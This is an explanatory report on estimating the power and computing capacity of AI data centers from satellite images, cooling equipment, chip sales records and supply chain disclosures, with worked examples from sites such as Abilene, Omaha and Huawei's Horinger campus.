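Construction follows a fairly regular order of clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof and outer walls, then cooling and electrical equipment. Satellite images only narrow down when workers finished each stage. If a roof is missing on March 1 and complete on May 1, workers finished it between those dates.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a typical sequence at a Google data center in Nebraska. Workers began clearing the land in November 2021. The second building had three cooling towers by late July 2024, and Epoch AI judged it operational in November, eight months after its roof was complete and as workers were finishing the towers. Epoch AI became confident of this only the following April, after another image showed no obvious construction. It judged the first building operational six months after its roof was complete. Both gaps are longer than the 150 days that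 Epoch AI normally assumes between a finished roof and operation, although the buildings may have started operating before the dates of the images used to judge them operational.

A building with all its outdoor equipment can still be unfinished inside. At a similar Google site in Iowa, the first building had every generator and cooling tower in place by the end of August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*. But construction was continuing and almost no cars were parked there, so Epoch AI dated the start of operation to November.

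Images support much weaker conclusions about buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will grow from 199,000 H100e to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. The whole increase comes from two buildings that Google had not started constructing by mid-May 2026. Epoch AI expects them because Google has cleared enough land, and it dates the first by assuming that construction will take one year and eight months, as it did for the third building. It also assumes much faster chips, since the site's power would rise by only two thirds. The cleared land is decent evidence that Google wants to expand in Omaha, but weak evidence of when it will.

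#### A press release against the pictures

Satellite images are often better for checking a company's claim about current progress than for predicting an opening date. In October 2024, Khazna, a data center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed soil inside a marked perimeter, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the site's steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days before this announcement, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

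Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but its schedule was also slipping. It first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then in April gave a date of December 2026 for the initial phase. Anyone watching the site could have seen that the first date was unrealistic. SynMax has tested more systematically how well construction milestones predict opening dates.

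### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to carry out of the building. The capacity of that equipment therefore limits how much power the computers can draw, and it usually stands outdoors where a satellite can see it. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then estimates each unit's cooling capacity from statistical relationships that it found in the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is arithmetic:

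IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights. If a building can remove 115 MW of heat and the overhead is 1.15, its IT power is 100 MW.

#### The Omaha towers

Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building at Google's Omaha site that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. It reports that the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and it compares this with a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton," or 4,396 watts of heat:

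144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but they don't seem to cover the same towers. The draft air permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) gives a total of 144,480 gallons a minute for 14 towers, seven at each of two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons a minute. The seven towers at one building would therefore circulate 72,240 gallons a minute and remove about 106 MW of heat.

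The 210.5 MW in Epoch AI's example probably covers both buildings, although the description assigns it to one. Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, which is plausible with 105 MW of cooling but much too low for 210 MW. If the figure does cover both, the model matches the permit almost exactly, for 14 towers. Read literally, the example overestimates the building's cooling by a factor of two. Even 105 MW is more cooling than 79 MW of IT power would need at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, so Epoch AI may have treated some of the cooling capacity as spare.

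### How accurate the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and satellites can't measure fan speed or water temperature. The errors have been smaller where Epoch AI could check them. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates there as near-perfect. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

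Those results probably overstate how accurate the model is on new cases, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data after first finding larger errors. Some reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips, so a close match could mean both figures are wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's overall margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so a site listed at 100 MW has a four in five chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. The record for site power has been growing by that factor about every five months. The uncertainty can make it unclear which of two similar sites is larger, but it hardly affects a comparison between a 100 MW site and a gigawatt campus.

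Adding up many sites reduces the error if some estimates are too high and others too low, but it doesn't correct a mistake that affects every estimate, such as a wrong assumption about how much spare cooling operators install.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they don't readily show the number or type of chips or the power consumed. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show chips directly but defends their use for broad estimates of capacity. Its example is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published capacity was 300 MW. That range is wide enough to partly support Heim and Pilz. The federation report's author had also helped Epoch AI annotate its images, so the endorsement is not independent.

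Substations can narrow the range a little. The Memphis utility published the capacity of one substation at Colossus as 150 MW. A second substation nearby was about the same size in satellite images, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility later said it would supply another 150 MW through it. Images taken during construction may also help, because the foundations can show where the rows of computers will go before the roof blocks the view.

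### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI trusts an estimate more when several kinds of evidence agree. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of the site's power capacity, and others from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and chips. Satellite images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each around the buildings, and substations and gas turbines at the edge of the campus. Crusoe had published figures for the site's power capacity and number of chips.

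Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building as the most trustworthy and consistent value. For eight buildings, this gives 1,176 MW, very close to the campus's planned 1.2 GW. The lowest of the six estimates would have given 1,112 MW and the highest 1,520 MW. Epoch AI judged which sources to believe rather than taking the midpoint of the range, which would have been 165 MW per building. The six sources may not be independent, because a developer sizes its substations, turbines and cooling for the same planned load. All of them could therefore match a plan that the finished site never reaches.

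Checking filings against satellite images worked well for the size of the buildings but didn't prevent a mistake about when they would open. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that on March 7, 2026, buildings 5 to 8 had roofs and the substation looked complete, but workers were still fitting out the interiors. On April 22, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operating on the whole campus. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of working buildings to two, moved its date for reaching 600 MW from April 1 to late May, and moved its date for buildings 7 and 8 from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

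### Buildings that analysts misread

The factor of 1.4 assumes that analysts have identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower model to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW for one building, far too much for a building of that size. That led Epoch AI to notice that the units were actually air-cooled condensers, which have fans like cooling towers but don't evaporate water and remove much less heat. A similar mistake that overstated a building's power by 50% might have gone unnoticed.

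Epoch AI initially counted five ordinary data centers and a tent at Meta's Prometheus site as AI buildings. In April 2026, an industry expert familiar with the project said the tent was not for AI and that Meta had put its 129,000 H100s in other buildings. Epoch AI removed all six from the total, which reduced the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Better images might not have prevented this error, because it isn't always possible to tell from the equipment outside a building which computers are inside.

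Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on them, yet a single one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Analysts have to rely instead on permits, company statements or comparisons with better-documented Amazon sites. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

### Huawei's campus in Horinger

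Satellite images are especially valuable where outsiders can't read many permits or contracts. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, is building a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus lies in three zones where satellite images show that villages were demolished to make room. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, Cottier and Bye describe how they estimated the campus's computing capacity.

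Cottier and Bye first had to decide which buildings were for AI. All three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. The cooling equipment had also not changed for at least six months, so the builders were probably not still installing it. Cottier and Bye therefore left out the North zone and estimated 286 MW of IT power for four buildings in the other two.

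The next step was to work out which buildings were running. In one image, condensed water vapor appears above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" because satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, when the moving blades are in a different place. These signs help because a building can look finished for months before anyone switches it on. A lack of vapor is weaker evidence, since vapor is harder to see in warm, dry weather.

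Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the evidence for each building.

| Building | Evidence of operation | Operating from | Site's IT power after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished exterior, moving fans | June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | Finished exterior, moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 87 MW |
| 5 | Finished exterior, moving fans | August 2026 | 170 MW |
| 2 | Local government notice of completion | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 MW |

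These totals are lower than the 286 MW from the cooling model because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks contain computers. That is the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. Epoch AI based the date for building 2 on a filing in which a local government announced that the building had passed a completion step around September 23, then added three months for installing servers.

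Satellites can't identify the chips either. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Epoch AI's estimates of which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus uses servers designed mainly for training and running large models. They estimated that the campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an H100, so the three working buildings had roughly 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

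Cottier and Bye checked this against Huawei's total sales. The campus would have used about 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. The check is only partly independent, because they had used the same sales data to choose the chips.

They concluded that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That conclusion is much firmer than the exact number of chips, because even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have had less than 13% of the 1.112 million H100e that Epoch AI then attributed to Colossus 2. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 MW, which makes it larger than New Carlisle in power as well. Horinger's estimated capacity is about 5.5% of the newer H100e figure.

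Most of the gap in compute comes from the difference in power, but the chips widen it considerably. Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power, and on these estimates it needs two and a half times as much power for each H100e. Comparing only megawatts would therefore greatly understate the American site's lead over the Chinese one.

A comparison between two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of them also Huawei's. Their search could have missed a large site, and Chinese companies may spread their chips over many smaller ones. Horinger may also grow. Epoch AI expects another building, now under construction, to open in early 2028, and according to an unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

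### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

Epoch AI measures its database's coverage by comparing the computing capacity of the listed sites with the world total implied by its estimates of chip sales. When the database launched in November 2025, 13 American sites accounted for about 15% of that total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Coverage had risen to 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. By December 3 the database had 99 sites, but coverage had risen only to 46% because companies were also installing chips elsewhere.

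The 90% confidence interval for the database's share of the world's AI computing capacity is wide, from 30% to 79%, because both the capacity of the listed sites and the world total are uncertain. This makes it risky to scale up from the listed sites to the whole world. Their 15.7 GW of IT power would imply about 34 GW worldwide at 46% coverage, but anything from 20 to 52 GW across the interval. These estimates also assume that the missing sites get as much computing from each megawatt as the listed ones do.

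Some kinds of data centers are more likely to be missing than others. With some exceptions, Epoch AI leaves out those that opened before 2024, and it has searched the United States more thoroughly than other countries. It is also more likely to miss sites below 100 MW, which attract less news and are harder to recognize in satellite images. Coverage of the largest training sites is therefore probably higher than 46%, at least in the United States.

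## Chip orders and chip sales

Analysts can use chip companies' accounts to estimate how many advanced AI chips the world has bought, because only a few companies design or make these chips and most of them report to investors every quarter. The estimate includes chips in buildings that nobody has found. It also provides some of the information missing from satellite images, which can show that a building has power and cooling, but not which chips are inside or whether any have arrived.

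### Records along the supply chain

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them but doesn't make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, which takes about three months for the most advanced designs. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data very quickly and comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Companies such as Foxconn and Dell build the finished chips into servers for the buyer to install.

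| Record | Where it appears | Rough lead before working chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contracts | Memory makers' earnings calls | Three to eight quarters | Companies keep most prices and volumes secret |
| Chip designers' purchase commitments | Quarterly accounts | One to ten quarters | Rise with prices as well as volumes |
| Wafer and packaging capacity | TSMC's quarterly calls, analysts' estimates | Two to six quarters | TSMC doesn't publish a count of AI wafers |
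| Order backlogs | Chip designers' statements | Up to five quarters | Each company chooses what to count |
| Chip sales | Quarterly accounts | About one quarter | No locations |
| Server makers' revenue | Monthly in Taiwan, quarterly in the US | One quarter or less | Includes ordinary servers |
| Buyers' capital spending | Quarterly accounts and forecasts | Up to four quarters | Includes buildings and power equipment |

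No company publishes these lead times. They are estimates based on production times and contract dates, and could be off by a quarter or two.

Memory contracts can reveal a limit on chip production long before the chips are made. In late 2025, SK Hynix and Micron both told investors that customers had agreed to buy their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2026. *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch AI converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and wafers they use. Reversing the calculation gives the number of chips that a given supply of memory allows. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes and the same peak speed, so a fixed supply of memory is enough for 43% fewer H200s than H100s.

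The same chip appears in several companies' accounts. Its memory is part of Micron's revenue, the finished chip is part of Nvidia's, the server is part of Dell's, and the buyer reports all of it as capital spending. Analysts can check these records against one another, but adding them up would count the chip several times.

### Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers

Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because of memory, according to the company's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports commitments of $390 billion in November.

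Nvidia splits the July total by fiscal year, which ends in late January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027. It had committed $92 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion for fiscal 2028 and $88 billion for fiscal 2029, but only $12 billion for all later years. The breakdown gives outsiders some view of chip production two and a half years ahead.

The commitments are closer to a minimum than a forecast. Nvidia expects parts and production to cost 27 to 28% of its revenue in fiscal 2028, so $87 billion of supplies would support roughly $315 billion of sales. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports an outlook that implies about $740 billion of sales. So in July, Nvidia had committed to less than half of the supplies it would need, and it signed many more contracts over the next three months.

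Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) and expected prices to rise further. Nvidia's orders can also take supplies from other chip designers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchasing effectively denies rivals enough production capacity. If so, a rise in Nvidia's commitments may partly mean fewer chips from its competitors, and adding it to a forecast of world production would be a mistake.

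### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish the number of chips it sells. Epoch AI estimates it by dividing the revenue from each type of chip by an average price:

chips sold = revenue from that type of chip ÷ average price

The three months to October 2025 are a good example because Nvidia disclosed most of the necessary figures in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its data center revenue was about $51 billion, including $8.2 billion for networking equipment, which leaves roughly $43 billion for computing. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of computing revenue comes from hardware. At 97%, hardware revenue would be $41.7 billion.

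About $2 billion came from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nearly all the rest came from the newer Blackwell generation. About two thirds of Blackwell revenue came from GB300 systems, and most of the remainder came from GB200 systems. According to Nvidia's specifications, each Blackwell chip in these systems has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. The table uses Epoch AI's price ranges.

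| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000 to $49,000 | 540,000 to 700,000 | 1.4 to 1.8 million |
| GB200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000 to $42,000 | 310,000 to 400,000 | 0.8 to 1.0 million |
| Hopper | $2.0 billion | $22,000 to $30,000 | 70,000 to 90,000 | 0.07 to 0.09 million |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 0.9 to 1.2 million | 2.2 to 2.9 million |

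A middle estimate is about 2.5 million H100e in one quarter, more than twice the capacity Epoch AI currently projects for Meta's Prometheus site.

The range is probably too narrow, because it allows only for uncertainty about prices. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. If the estimate for this quarter was too low by the same proportion, the true figure was close to 3.0 million H100e, slightly above the top of the range. Epoch AI suggests that its prices may be too high or that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong chip generation. For the H100 and H200, its model gave 4.3 million chips, compared with Huang's figure of 4 million.

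Estimates for other companies rest on less direct evidence. Google doesn't publish how many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, it buys. To estimate the number, Epoch AI starts with the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and estimates Google's share of it. It then estimates the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies mainly on a figure the company disclosed, and for Huawei on other analysts' estimates.

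Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total for all these companies at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that estimate to January 2026 and reports that the chips would need over 10 GW of power. Nvidia's sales in the three months to October 2025 therefore equaled about a sixth of all AI computing capacity sold until then.

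#### From sales to owners

Epoch AI also estimates which companies own the chips. It uses these estimates to infer which chips a data center contains when it knows only the site's power. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of two recent TPU models.

Epoch AI bases its figures for xAI's chip ownership on its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's partly on Amazon's data centers. If an analyst used those figures to check the site estimates, the two would agree even if both were wrong. Epoch AI avoids this by using only the independent parts of the ownership data for its site estimates.

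### The quarter between sale and use

Epoch AI allows a quarter between the sale of chips and their deployment. In that time, a server maker may still have to build the chips into racks, and the buyer has to install, connect and test them. Most of the chips that Nvidia sold in the three months to October 2026 would therefore start working around the turn of the year.

The assumed installation time matters because sales are growing fast. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, up 21% from the quarter before. If chips took two quarters to install, an analyst who assumed one would overestimate the new capacity that starts up in a quarter by about a fifth. One quarter is a reasonable average when buildings are ready, but it can be far too short when they aren't.

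### The $500 billion order book

In the fall of 2025 Nvidia said it had "visibility" of $500 billion in revenue from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, for 2025 and 2026. Colette Kress, its CFO, confirmed in November that about $150 billion of this had already shipped, which left $350 billion for the next 14 months. She also expected the total to grow as more orders arrived.

Nvidia's later results provide a test of the figure. The first row of the table uses Nvidia's forecast for that quarter and assumes that data centers accounted for 90% of revenue. The last row counts only the part of Nvidia's next quarter that falls in 2026, based on the company's revenue forecast of $130 billion for that quarter, as reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

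| Period | Data center revenue |
|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | About $58 billion |
| February to April 2026 | $75 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $89 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $108 billion |
| November and December 2026 | About $83 billion |
| Total | About $413 billion |

This is 18% more than the remaining $350 billion, or about 15% more after subtracting a few billion dollars a quarter for older chips. But the $150 billion of earlier shipments looks too high, because Nvidia's entire data center revenue from February to October 2025 was $131.4 billion, and perhaps $20 billion of that came from Hopper chips. Over the two years, Blackwell and Rubin should bring in around $520 billion, only slightly more than Nvidia announced.

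An error of about 4% is much smaller than the errors in grid queues. But the test covers only one company during a boom, and Nvidia could fill the gap with new orders if a customer withdrew. The test also measures revenue rather than computing capacity. Nvidia plans to raise prices in early 2027, so part of its expected 75% growth in fiscal 2028 will come from higher prices.

### The H20 write-down

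Orders and commitments can suddenly lose their value if a government changes its export rules. Nvidia made the H20, a slower version of its Hopper chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. Analysts estimate that it sold about a million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had already built up stock and committed to buying more parts, and it couldn't easily sell the chips elsewhere. It recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. It recovered little of this later, reversing $180 million the next quarter.

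The government agreed that summer to grant licenses, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025. Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China. An analyst who added the old sales back to a forecast when the rule changed would have been wrong again.

The loss was much smaller in computing capacity than in dollars. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025 before the restriction took effect. At Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $13,000, that was 350,000 to 460,000 chips. But an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so these chips equaled 53,000 to 69,000 H100e. Peak speed understates how useful the H20 is for answering users' questions, because that work depends heavily on memory.

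Nvidia's forecasts now exclude sales of data center computing chips to China. Another ban on those sales would therefore do less damage to its current outlook, but new limits on sales to other countries could still hurt it.

### Over-ordering in a shortage

Buyers have a reason to exaggerate their needs when chips are scarce, much as developers do when they request grid connections. Suppose customers need a million chips and the supplier can make only 700,000. If each customer expects to receive 70% of its order, it will order enough for that 70% to cover its needs, and total orders will rise to about 1.43 million. The supplier may then expand production to meet demand that disappears once the shortage ends.

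Orders have exceeded demand before. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after customers over-ordered during the dot-com boom. Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion in 2022, when demand for its gaming chips fell after a long shortage. The charge was partly for supplies it had promised to buy but no longer needed.

In August 2026 Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth "doubling next year," while supply would allow growth of only about 70%. These forecasts are weaker evidence than the supply figure, because a customer loses little by overstating its needs. Firm orders are better evidence than forecasts, and Nvidia said every major hyperscaler had already placed them for its Vera Rubin systems.

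Nvidia's financing of its customers makes those orders harder to interpret. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI companies, and it expects companies it supports financially to account for roughly a quarter of its business next year. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing. The chips will add computing capacity if customers install them, but some of these orders might shrink if Nvidia stopped helping to pay for them.

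So far there is little sign of a large chip surplus. Nvidia said in August that customers were fully using its chips in every cloud it serves. But the company has an interest in saying so, and customers don't publish how many chips they have in storage.

### Chips without a building

In early November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company was now short of finished buildings with power, rather than chips. He said he could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," but didn't say how many. Months earlier, analysts had reported that Microsoft was giving up more than 2 GW of planned data center capacity.

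Less than three weeks later, Nvidia told investors that its installed chips were "fully utilized." Both statements could be true, because chips in a warehouse aren't installed. But an estimate that added Nvidia's sales to Microsoft's working capacity after one quarter would have been too high.

Chips and buildings therefore have to be counted together. The scarcer of the two determines how much computing capacity a company can use:

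working chips = the smaller of chips delivered and (available IT power ÷ IT power per chip)

A GB300 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, or 2.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and other computing equipment. A company needs 1.2 GW of IT power to run 500,000 of them. If only 900 MW is ready, the company can run 375,000, leaving 125,000 unused. Buying 100,000 more would not increase the number it could run until another building opened.

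The rule works best for individual companies because national totals can hide a mismatch between chips and power. Suppose one company has 500,000 chips but power for only 300,000, while another has 300,000 chips and power for 500,000. Together they have enough power for all 800,000 chips, but only 600,000 can run. The first company can solve this by renting space from the second, but agreeing on terms and installing the chips may take months.

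### Will chips become the bottleneck?

By the fall of 2026, some analysts thought the shortage might move from buildings back to chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected about 50 GW of data centers to open worldwide in 2027. They counted more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses. They argued that if buildings open that quickly, memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

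Nvidia's revenue outlook gives this argument some support. Kress said Nvidia earns about $25 billion for each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. If fiscal 2028 revenue reaches $740 billion and data centers again account for 93% of it, Nvidia would sell about $690 billion of data center equipment. That equipment would amount to 17 GW if it were all Vera Rubin, or 19 GW if a fifth of the revenue still came from Blackwell.

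If Nvidia's figures cover only IT power, then cooling and other losses would raise the requirement to between 21 and 27 GW of facility power, about half of the 50 GW. The rest wouldn't necessarily stand empty, because Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips and ordinary cloud services need space too. 75% more revenue needn't require 75% more power, because the newer systems cost much more per gigawatt.

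The conversion from revenue to gigawatts is uncertain. In November 2025, Huang put Nvidia's revenue from a gigawatt of Blackwell systems at about $30 billion, 20% more than Kress's later figure. With higher prices for Vera Rubin, the same revenue would correspond to even fewer buildings.

Nvidia also expects supply to limit its sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028. This is evidence of a chip shortage, but Nvidia is not a neutral source, because it benefits when investors believe it could sell more than it can make.

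Nvidia's own statements provide contrary evidence. In August 2026 it called securing land, power and buildings "the next critical phase" of AI construction, and Huang said companies often have to secure sites two or three years ahead. That month Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations so that OpenAI could lease 4.25 GW at SB Energy's campus in Ohio. A chip company would have little reason to take that risk if its customers could easily find buildings.

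Nvidia gave a narrower explanation for the support, saying that AI companies are growing faster than their credit allows. The first Ohio building is also not expected to be ready until fiscal 2029, so companies could be short of chips in 2027 while struggling to secure sites for 2029. Memory contracts and chip supply are probably the better guide to how much total computing capacity can grow in 2027. Site records are more useful for later years, and for companies like Oracle whose buildings may still lack power.

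### Where the chips go

Chip sales data contain almost no information about where the chips are installed. Nvidia splits its data center revenue between hyperscalers ($48.7 billion in the three months to July 2026) and all other customers ($40.3 billion), and neither figure identifies a site. Amazon has agreed to deploy 2 million more Nvidia chips by the middle of 2028, but the agreement doesn't show which of its data centers will receive them.

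Sales by country can also be misleading. In Nvidia's fiscal 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its sales there, because many companies use Singapore for invoicing. Chips can also change hands or cross borders after the sale, which matters to governments that want to track them.

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish who uses them either. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use, and Nvidia says that even hyperscalers rent capacity from smaller clouds. Assigning Oracle's chips only to Oracle would miss much of OpenAI's capacity, while assigning them to both companies would count them twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset on how much computing capacity each developer uses for research, training and serving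 customers.

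## From a site's power capacity to training compute

An analyst can estimate a site's computing speed from its IT power and data on chip sales, usually with a modest error. It is much harder to estimate how much of the site a company will use to train a single model, and for how long, because companies publish very little about this.

### The conversion

The calculation starts by turning power into chips:

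chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. Server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead accounts for the other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI uses an IT overhead factor of 1.14 for every type of chip. For Nvidia chips, it calculates server overhead from the company's data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined overhead factor of 1.74, based on Nvidia's GB200 system, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts of IT power.

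The number of chips then gives the site's computing capacity:

H100e = chip quantity × peak 8-bit speed ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Training compute depends on what the company does with that capacity:

training FLOP = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization × seconds × share of the site used

Analysts can easily get the chip speed or the chip count wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity," a mode that skips some of the arithmetic and that most training runs don't use, so analysts have to halve the number. Nvidia also sells a "GB200 superchip" that contains two B200 chips. Epoch AI finds that people who talk about 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, not 100,000. An analyst who made both mistakes would overestimate a site's capacity by a factor of four.

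### Stargate Abilene as an example

The Stargate campus in Abilene is a good test because its developer, Crusoe, disclosed both the IT power of each building (103 MW) and the number of Blackwell chips in it (50,000). Nvidia rates the chips in its GB200 systems at up to 1,200 watts, or about 2,090 watts with both overheads. At that rate, 103 MW would run about 49,300 chips, less than 2% below Crusoe's figure. Crusoe's figure must count individual GPUs, because 50,000 superchips, with two GPUs each, would have needed about 209 MW per building.

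The eight buildings have room for 400,000 chips, or 1.019 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. If all of them worked on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilization, the run would use

1.019 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 290 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and about 12 times that of Grok 4. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

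No company could have finished such a run at Abilene yet. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around November 1. A 100-day run on the whole campus could therefore not end before February 2027. By the same estimates, only four buildings were operating between late May and early September, so a run over the summer could have used at most half as much compute.

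### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the Abilene example.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Resulting training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site capacity | 1.019 million H100e | A factor of 1.4 either way | 4.4 to 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Utilization | 35% | 15 to 35% | 2.6 to 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Duration | 100 days | 90 to 165 days | 5.5 to 10.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
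| Share of the site used | 100% | 10 to 100% | 0.6 to 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The share of the site contributes the most uncertainty, accounting for more than three quarters of the combined variance on a logarithmic scale if the four inputs vary independently. Better satellite images would reduce this uncertainty very little.

The range for site capacity is based on the usual error for IT power. It is too wide for Abilene, where Crusoe disclosed the chips, but too narrow for a site whose chips are unknown. xAI's first Colossus data center needed about 139 MW of IT power when it had 100,000 H100s. At that rate, Abilene's 824 MW would support only 593,000 H100e, 42% less than it does with Blackwell chips.

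The utilization range comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The 35% in the example is therefore at the optimistic end. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, uses chips less efficiently because the model must generate many attempts. The article's main text assumes 5 to 20% for this stage, while its appendix gives 1 to 10%. At 5%, the whole Abilene campus would perform only 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

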